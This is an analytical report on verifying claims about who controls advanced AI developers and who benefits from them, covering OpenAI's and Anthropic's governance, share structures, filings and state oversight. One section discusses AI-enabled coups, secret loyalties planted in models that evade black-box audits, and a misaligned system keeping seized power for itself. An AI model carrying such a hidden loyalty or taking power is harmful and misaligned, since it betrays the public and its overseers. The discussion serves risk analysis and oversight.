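# How claims about who controls advanced AI and who benefits from it can be verified

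## What is being claimed, and what would count as checking it?

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them or buy from them, make public claims about who controls these systems and who will benefit from them. Rivals, critics and people who expect to lose out dispute many of those claims. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. A company's account of itself may be accurate, but it is not verification, because the company chose what to include. Monitoring means collecting outside evidence repeatedly. It is needed because control and benefits can change after a check.

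OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, makes claims about both control and benefit. Its *Our structure* says that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group. It also says that both share a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the Foundation's control as what keeps this mission central. "Control" and "benefit" each cover several separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

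### What "control" can mean

Formal control is the legal right to appoint, remove or overrule those who run an AI developer. OpenAI's case rests mostly on this kind of control. The Foundation holds special voting rights, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake was larger than the Foundation's, so ownership percentages alone do not show who has formal control. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) highlights a special "Class N" share that lets the Foundation control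 the board even if it sells its whole 26%.

Operational control is the practical ability to train, change, run or stop an AI system. It depends on who holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and who has enough compute (specialised chips and the calculation they perform) to train and run it. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a critical assessment of the restructuring, interprets the Foundation's rights as including the legal power to halt a model's release. However, the share terms cannot show whether the directors would hear of a problem in time, or whether engineers were already running the model inside the company.

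Who controls an AI system also depends on whether the model has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to advance one person's or group's interests. Someone who tampered with training could gain some control over the system without changing the board, the staff or the servers, so evidence of a secret loyalty has to come from the model itself or from the records of how developers trained it.

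The state can also have power over a developer. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, disabling both models for every user. A share register would not have revealed this power beforehand. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The government's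 power was therefore limited: it could get the models withdrawn quickly, but it had still not obtained the uses it wanted. It would be too crude to say either that the state controls the developer or that the developer is independent.

### What "benefit" can mean

Money is the easiest part to count. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. For these holdings to benefit people, the Foundation has to turn some of them into cash and spend it in ways that reach people.

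People also dispute whether the nonprofit's 26% stake is fair. The restructuring removed the old caps on investors' profits, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The two sides can agree on the share register and still disagree about what the nonprofit gave up, because that depends on how they value a small chance of enormous profits.

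Access means being able to use AI systems, in practice as well as on paper. Resources are the chips, electricity, data and trained staff that let a country or a university run its own systems instead of renting someone else's. Outcomes are changes in people's income, health, safety and political freedom. One of these can easily occur without another. A clinic may have access to a good model without any change in its patients' health, and patients who have never used an AI system may benefit from a drug that one helped to discover.

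Checking a claim about outcomes also requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to a group without the AI system or promise being assessed. Rising incomes in a country that adopted AI are weak evidence that AI raised them if they were rising just as fast before.

OpenAI's mission statement does not specify what benefiting "all of humanity" means. If it means that every person must end up better off, the claim is false if even one group loses. It could also mean only that total gains exceed total losses, in which case the claim could be true despite a great deal of harm to particular people. People also dispute the arrival of the technology the mission concerns, so for now an outsider can check the preparations more easily than the result.

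The table below gives one checkable version of each kind of claim. The wording is illustrative, and those named in the table may not have made these exact statements.

| Kind of claim | A version precise enough to check | Evidence that bears on it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal control | The Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group without another shareholder's consent | Company charter, share terms, side agreements | Whether it would ever use the right |
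| Operational control | Only a named group can copy the weights or start a large training run | Access logs, data-centre records, staff testimony | Copies and machines outside the records |
| Model loyalties | The model gives no person or group hidden favours | Tests of the model, training data | Triggers that nobody thought to test |
| State power | No government can force the withdrawal of a model without a public ruling | Statutes, contracts, orders served on the developer | Secret orders and informal pressure |
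| Money | The Foundation will pay a stated sum to stated groups by a stated date | Accounts, grant records, bank transfers | Whether the money helped |
| Access | Residents of a given country can use the same model on the same terms as Americans | Test accounts, price lists, usage data | Whether using it does them any good |
| Resources | A partner country will receive a stated number of chips and decide how to use them | Delivery records, inspections | Whether the supplier can still cut them off |
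| Outcomes | A group is better off than it would have been without the AI system | Surveys, comparison groups | Other causes of the same change |

### The parts of a check

A check has six parts: a precise claim, a baseline, evidence, a verifier with access, a standard of proof and a consequence. One claim that could be checked this way is that the Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

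The claim first needs to be made more precise. "Release" might mean only a public launch, or also include use by OpenAI's own staff. "Can" might mean that the Foundation has the right on paper, or that it could exercise that right within a day.

The next step is to establish a baseline, which here is what the company would have done anyway. If the Foundation approves every release that management proposes, the record doesn't show whether its veto is real. Only cases where the Foundation and management disagree can show that. Such disagreements may seldom be visible, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

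Evidence and access go together, because a verifier can only weigh what it gets to see. UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, lists four ways to subject AI developers to verification:

- audits by people who have some access to the developer
- software that keeps records which are hard to falsify
- hardware that attests to what it has been doing
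- legal protection for employees who report on their employers

The Board thinks external oversight is still needed when developers report on themselves. It also says that verifiers can establish, today or soon, how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and use, where the chips are, and where training data came from. Current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party, so minutes and interviews would probably provide better evidence about the veto than any inspection of the model.

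The standard of proof is how confident the verifier must be before it announces a finding. A journalist, a civil court and a government about to impose sanctions will and should set it at different levels, because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. The level needs to be set in advance, or each side will argue afterwards for whichever one suits it.

Last, somebody has to act on the finding. The Board says verification should detect violations, deter them, and let honest parties build confidence by demonstrating compliance. A good test is enough for detection, but deterrence also requires a penalty that a would-be violator expects to suffer.

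### False claims, vague claims and promises

Many disputed claims about AI cannot be checked, because no possible evidence could contradict them. Before its restructuring, OpenAI said that the nonprofit's new stake would exceed $100 billion and that growing resources would allow "historic levels of community impact". The first claim could be checked when the restructuring closed, and by OpenAI's own valuation the stake did exceed $100 billion. The second cannot be checked because it has no unit, date or baseline. The sensible response is to ask the company what it means, and to treat a refusal to answer as modestly informative.

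Vagueness can also keep a dispute going when both sides agree on the facts. About a year after the restructuring, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, found that two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. It gave the grade "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". OpenAI could accept the count and reject the grade, because the critics want a board that is independent of the investors' interests, while the company uses "control" to mean a legal right to appoint and remove directors.

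Promises need different treatment again. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit will go on overseeing and controlling the for-profit, adding "That will not change." Nobody can verify today whether that is true. A checker can ask whether the promise appears in a binding document, who could alter that document, who could sue over a breach, and what the people who made the promise would gain or lose by breaking it. The checker can then look at intervals to see whether the promise is still being kept. Keeping it for one year is weak evidence that it will be kept in a year when doing so means giving up far more.

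### Why mistakes here could be catastrophic

If nobody can establish who controls a powerful AI system, a small group might use it to take over a state. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have needed help from many others. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and both can refuse. AI systems able to do that work would remove the need for their cooperation, and so remove a check on seizing power.

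The argument has three risk factors, which are the starting point for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an experiment on small models. First, the head of a government, an army or a company could openly deploy an AI workforce loyal to that person alone. Second, someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that other institutions then adopt and trust. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that matter for a coup, such as planning, weapons design or cyberattack, so that nobody else could mount a defence. Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies that include audits for secret loyalties, strong information security at AI projects, and government rules on legitimate uses of AI in military and official settings. Such audits and rules only help if someone can check them.

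Parts of this argument are still forecasts. AI would have to replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, including in the use of physical force. The plotters' systems would also have to stay well ahead of anything that courts, loyal troops and rival developers could use against them. If several companies have comparable models, exclusive access largely disappears, but the two loyalty problems remain.

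A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raises a different doubt, about whether the human plotter would win. The plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might then keep the power for itself. This possibility hardly makes the attempt less worrying, and it means that identifying the person behind a system may not tell you who ends up in charge.

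Some survey evidence shows how seriously specialists take the broader problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Each of the 272 panel members rated the risks within their own expertise. The mean estimated probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if organisations and governments added no AI-specific safeguards, and 11% if they added pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

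These figures support treating the concentration of power as a serious risk, but they do not give the probability of an AI-enabled coup. They summarise panellists' beliefs, and there is no record of past cases to test them against. The category joins control and benefits, so a panellist worried about inequality and one worried about dictatorship could give the same answer. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to institutions, or a loss above $100 billion, and a loss of that size is a far lower bar than a coup. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

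The other worry is that states will act on a false belief. Suppose a government thinks a rival is close to an AI system that would give the rival lasting dominance, and that the rival means to shut everyone else out. The government may respond by racing, cutting its own safety testing, or trying to sabotage the rival's data centres. If the belief is wrong, all of that danger comes from a failure to establish the facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a real risk that developments in frontier AI will raise tension and feed an arms race, and thinks trusted ways of verifying claims could help.

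Honesty may not be enough to calm such a fear. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) is mainly about whether governments will keep the ability to restrain AI development, but two of its points apply here. A state that has honestly declared all its chips must still convince rivals that it has hidden no others at its military sites, where it least wants inspectors. A state that has deleted a dangerous model may be unable to prove it, because the weights of even the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte and can be copied like any other file.

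It is less clear that verification would solve the problem. Some fears of exclusion are accurate. The order of June 2026 did bar every foreign national from two leading models, and no inspection would have reassured them. Checking can also create new suspicion, since data about a computing site's location or capacity may reveal other strategic information. The Board reports that expert estimates for checks built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, at least between rival states. Trying is still reasonable, but the tools may not be ready when a crisis comes.

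### What a clean report is worth

Both worries depend on how far a check should change anyone's mind, and we can calculate this with Bayes' rule. The answer depends partly on the check's detection probability (the chance that it finds a violation when there is one) and its false-alarm rate (the chance that it reports a violation when there is none).

Suppose that, before any audit, an observer puts the chance that a developer has a hidden controller at 10%. The audit has a detection probability of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These numbers are invented for the example. Now picture 1,000 developers to which the same figures apply:

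| | Alarm | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden controller | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No hidden controller | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 developers with a clean report, 40 have a hidden controller, so a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden controller from 10% to 40/895, or about 4.5%. Of the 105 that set off an alarm, 60 have a hidden controller, so an alarm raises the chance to 60/105, or about 57%. In probabilities, the second result is (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05).

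Neither result settles the matter. The 57% chance of a hidden controller after an alarm would just satisfy a court that asks whether something is more likely than not, but it would fall far short of the criminal standard. Whether the 4.5% chance after a clean report is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a hidden controller would be 20 times as bad as wrongly acting against an innocent developer, acting makes sense whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, which is only slightly above 4.5%.

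An observer's initial suspicion matters as much as the audit. An observer who starts at 1% should rise only to about 11% after an alarm, because at that starting level most alarms are false. A rival government that starts at 50% should still be at about 30% after a clean report. Both can reason correctly from the same document and still disagree widely, which is one reason a single inspection seldom ends a dispute between adversaries.

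A weak test makes this worse. If the detection probability is no higher than the false-alarm rate, the result carries no information and the observer should stay at 10% either way. Real tests can come close to that. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checks that used only the inputs and outputs of small models mostly missed a loyalty the researchers had planted, and models without it sometimes looked loyal.

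Repeating an audit helps only if the second one could catch what the first missed. If two independent audits, each as accurate as the one in the example, both come back clean, the chance of a hidden controller falls from 10% to about 1.9%. If the second team asks the same people the same questions, and the hidden controller has prepared for them, the chance stays near 4.5%, as it was after the first clean report.

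## What do ownership records and share filings prove about who controls an AI developer?

A company's charter, the terms of each class of its shares, and agreements between its shareholders determine who formally controls it. These documents are good evidence because courts will enforce them, even against the company that wrote them. Anthropic published an unusually full set in October 2026, when it registered its shares for sale to the public. They show fairly precisely who can appoint its directors but reveal much less about who can put pressure on those directors.

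### How ownership, votes and board seats come apart

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholder meetings, including on who sits on the board. The board runs the company or supervises the managers who do. In Delaware, the US state where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's charter can create classes of shares with only some of these rights.

At Anthropic, ownership and control differ widely. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven co-founders that total about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether the count of all shares includes unissued ones, such as those promised to employees. Yet the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the sale price, according to The Tech Portal's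 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but the special shares they hold as business partners give them almost no voting rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up, elects directors but has no financial stake.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

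The statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* fairly describes the effect as "legal latitude" to consider wider harms and benefits alongside profit. The law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only stockholders, not the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's sale price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough.

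Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to explain the effect of public benefit corporation status to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. The status therefore proves that Anthropic's board is allowed to give up profit for its mission, but it is weak evidence that the board will do so.

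### Anthropic's five classes of shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, amended the statement on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and set a price range on 10 November.

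Much of the October filing described shares that Anthropic would create only when the sale went through, and the sale has now taken place. Anthropic set the sale price on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* and the Tech Portal both report 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion.

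The table follows the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including elections of directors outside Class T |
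| N | Mainly business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes the "Class T directors" |

On general matters, the founders' single Class F share has 501 votes for every 499 that other shareholders hold. That ratio would stay the same even if Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares. The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote, so the founders' pledge to donate most of their equity would not weaken their control.

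"The founders" are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote in Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calculates that any four can therefore direct the 50.1%, and notes that Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Lichtenberg reports, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Public investors could then decide a vote, but otherwise they cannot outvote the founders.

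Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's Class N shares could gain a vote that Amazon doesn't have.

### Counting the seats on the board

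According to the registration statement, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board (four of seven, according to The Tech Portal). A more detailed count by the Associated Press leads to a different view of the trust's power.

| Seat | Who fills it | Can the trust fill it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trust | Yes |
| 2 | The trust | Yes |
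| 3 | The trust | Yes |
| 4 | General shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | No |
| 5 | General shareholders, as above | No |
| 6 | General shareholders, as above | No |
| 7 | The trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent | No |

The seventh director also can't be removed without the agreement of the nominating committee, which the founders expect to control. Both descriptions can be true if the seventh director counts as a Class T director and the word "generally" allows for this exception. But someone who read only the cover page would conclude that the trust could replace a majority of the board at will. By the Associated Press's count, the trust can replace three directors, one short of a majority.

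The founders can similarly fill three seats on their own, but they cannot put their candidate in the seventh unless the trust nominates that person. Each side can veto the director who would break a tie between them. Control of a divided board may therefore depend on who holds the seventh seat and what happens while it is empty.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found one of the trust's four board seats vacant in early October, months after the director Jay Kreps had resigned. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes. If the charter still has that rule, an empty seventh seat favours the founders because the six remaining directors can tie, and the founders' committee could keep the seat empty by refusing to consent to a new director.

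A Reuters story carried by KSL shows how Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came to sit on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power. The trust's formal majority thus allowed Amodei, a founder, to join the committee that can block the trust's choice for the deciding seat. A reader would next need to check who can replace the committee's members, because the consent rule protects the founders less than it seems to if a board majority can do so at will.

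Even with all four of its directors on the board, the trust would not run Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to act through the board, and its directors might disagree with it. Gadinis makes the same point about everyday decisions. Under the pre-sale charter that loops describes, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Advance warning gives the trust time to act through its directors but no power to veto the step itself.

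### Who can override the trust?

For about three years, nobody outside Anthropic could properly establish who controlled the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a way for experts to gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published.

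The charter alone could not settle the dispute. It described the trust's special shares accurately but gave an incomplete account of the trust's power, because a separate trust agreement could take away what the charter protected. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online reading of an earlier version, concluded that the shares would last until the trust itself chose to convert them. loops found the same protection in the version of September 2026, and inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the trust operated under undisclosed terms.

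The trust agreement became public four days later. Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1 to the registration statement and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) had described a paper that gave this power to a supermajority of investors. Mowshowitz's reading should count for more because he had the published filing, and anyone can now check his reading against the exhibits.

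If he is right, insiders are a greater threat to the trust than the investors who bought shares in November. The founders would need employees to side with them, which is a real obstacle when the staff believe in the mission, but less of one when many of them own shares whose value depends on a decision the trust opposes. Employees who leave for a competitor in protest also lose this vote, because the rules take Class E shares from anyone who joins a rival.

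Each continuing founder has one vote, so if departures left only three, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The Class F share lapses after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, which would slow any attempt to take it over. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share lapses.

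The trustees would then matter a great deal. Lichtenberg names the four who held seats in October, when a fifth seat was empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the think tank Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic has said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A filing can prove that the trustees have the power to appoint directors, but it can hardly prove that they would recognise a dangerous decision in time.

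### What stands behind a prospectus, and what does not

A prospectus is much stronger evidence than a company's website, even though the company writes both, because a false prospectus is expensive for the people responsible. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or leaves something out that makes it misleading, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors, the people who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. A wilful lie in the document can also be a crime.

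The SEC does not certify that a prospectus is accurate. The cover page of Anthropic's carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that telling investors otherwise is a criminal offence. SEC staff can question a filing and ask for changes, but they do not visit the company to check whether the trustees are independent.

The exhibits are better evidence than the prospectus for rights that the exhibits themselves create. The charter creates the Class F share's 50.1% vote, so the vote exists whether or not Anthropic describes it honestly elsewhere. The charter can't establish that the trustees are independent, because that depends on friendships, future jobs and private conversations. Anthropic's belief that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" is even harder to test. A court can ask whether the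 company sincerely held that opinion and whether it left out facts that undermined it, but would struggle to call the opinion false.

Securities law also protects investors' money rather than the public's interest in who controls AI. Under the 1933 Act's main provision on registration statements, damages depend on how far the shares' value has fallen below the price a buyer paid, with that price capped at the offering price. While Anthropic trades above $83, buyers have no such loss to recover. The price might even rise if the trust turned out to be weaker than the prospectus suggested, because many investors would welcome fewer limits on profit. Buyers who paid more than the offering price can sue under other fraud rules, but they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

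SEC rules let a company withhold terms from the commercial contracts it files if it treats those terms as private or confidential and judges them not to be material. Large parts of Anthropic's contracts are blacked out under these rules, including prices for computing equipment and the revenue targets attached to funding from Google.

Once a company is listed, it must keep disclosing changes, which brings outsiders closer to monitoring it than a single disclosure would. A listed American company must normally report within four business days a change of directors or a charter amendment that shareholders have not already seen in voting papers. An observer can therefore learn fairly quickly who takes the seventh seat.

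### Registers of beneficial owners

Most AI developers, and many of their suppliers, do not sell shares to the public. For private companies, the nearest equivalent to a prospectus is a beneficial-ownership register. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or directs a company, even if its shares are in someone else's name. Governments built these registers mainly to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies.

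The American ownership register covers very little. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control. In March 2025, the Treasury's financial-crime office issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Under that rule, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must report, and they don't have to name American owners. The reports go to the authorities and some banks, not to the public. Even the original law exempted listed companies and large operating businesses, so it could not have been used to check a developer of Anthropic's size.

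European Union countries keep registers of who owns the companies formed there, but the public lost its general right to read them in November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that open access interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering and related crimes, and gave member states until July 2026 to put this into national law. A journalist investigating who controls an AI company may have to show that the investigation concerns such crimes.

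Registers also depend on thresholds, which can miss people who hold control jointly. Each of Anthropic's founders owns less than 2% of the company, and a seventh of the Class F vote comes to about 7% of all votes. A register that listed only people with 25% of the shares or votes would include none of them, although any four together can win a general shareholder vote. Both American and European rules add a broader test of control, and EU rules fall back on senior managers when no owner can be found. The register might then correctly name the chief executive but omit both the voting arrangement and the trust.

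American law requires investors in listed companies to disclose a holding above 5% of a class of voting shares. An investor who holds only non-voting Class N shares does not have to disclose them under this rule, whatever they are worth.

### Power that does not appear as ownership

A side agreement can give someone voting power over shares they don't own. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, contracts that let him cast their votes. Rijo found these among the filing's exhibits. A list of shareholders would show the charities but not who casts their votes. Securities law required the contracts to be disclosed because Anthropic was selling shares. A private developer could make the same arrangement without disclosing it.

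Lenders can gain influence without owning any shares. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The targets are blacked out, so outsiders can see that this condition exists but cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing them.

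Such terms give a creditor more leverage the more a company needs the money. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, so it could probably resist a creditor's demand for now. But its total commitments were about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it will have to keep growing or raising money to pay for them.

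Suppliers of computing power have another way to put pressure on Anthropic, which cannot train or run its models without them. Anthropic has named Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner, and gets further capacity from Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and two other technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. The suppliers are more important to Anthropic than their shareholdings suggest, since even one with no vote could delay a delivery. These filings contain no evidence that any supplier has used such pressure to change a safety decision.

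A good way to check such dependence is to read the other party's filings, since the developer did not write them. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's prospectus records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops competing AI models, so a rival can withdraw part of Anthropic's computing supply within about three months. This method can miss deals, though. Cape Fear Advisors found a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

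Governments can overrule a company without owning any of it, as the June 2026 order to suspend foreign access to two Claude models showed. Anthropic can sometimes challenge the government in court. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investor guide, reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company by labeling it a supply-chain risk.

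## Can regulators and courts tell whether a public mission governs a company's decisions?

Regulators and courts can easily confirm that a company has written a public mission into its rules, but finding out whether the mission changes what the company does is much harder. A mission governs a decision only if the directors would have chosen differently without it, so regulators and courts need evidence of why the directors chose as they did. Most of that evidence is inside the company, in minutes, messages and people's memories. OpenAI is the most useful case to study because two state attorneys general put its duties in writing, its leaders testified under oath in a federal trial, and one of those attorneys general has since sued it.

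### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. OpenAI then proposed the present arrangement, which leaves the Foundation in control of the company. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the commitments to California. The commitments to Delaware are in a separate statement, which *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises.

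The two sets of commitments largely match. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett calls this a "pretty active role" for the committee.

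California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the deal's concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Critics were less satisfied, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan.

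The memorandum is weaker as verification than as a contract. In it, Bonta stated that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told and shown his office, whereas Delaware hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal. California has some protection, because Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. That gives OpenAI a reason to be honest, but California could use the condition only if someone discovered an omission.

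### Which duties can be checked by looking?

Anyone with the right document can check OpenAI's compliance with some of its duties, but other duties require a judgement about whether the company did enough or acted for the right reasons. The table sorts the main duties in the California memorandum this way. The verdicts come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by five people at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

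| Check | Duty | What would settle it | Critics' verdict, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | The Foundation keeps its special shares and appoints the company's directors | Charter, share register | Compliant |
| Look | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles | Its website | Compliant |
| Look | The safety committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Lists of directors | Presumed compliant |
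| Look | Another director does the same within a year | Lists of directors | To be determined |
| Look | The company has audit, pay and nominating committees | Committee records | Uncertain |
| Look | The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The report | To be determined |
| Look | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control | The attorney general's files | Presumed compliant |
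| Judge | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Their reasons for each decision | Potentially noncompliant |
| Judge | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The Foundation's workload and support | Potentially noncompliant |
| Judge | Most of the company's directors are independent | Their business ties | Potentially noncompliant |
| Judge | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | Safeguards and their effects | Partially compliant |

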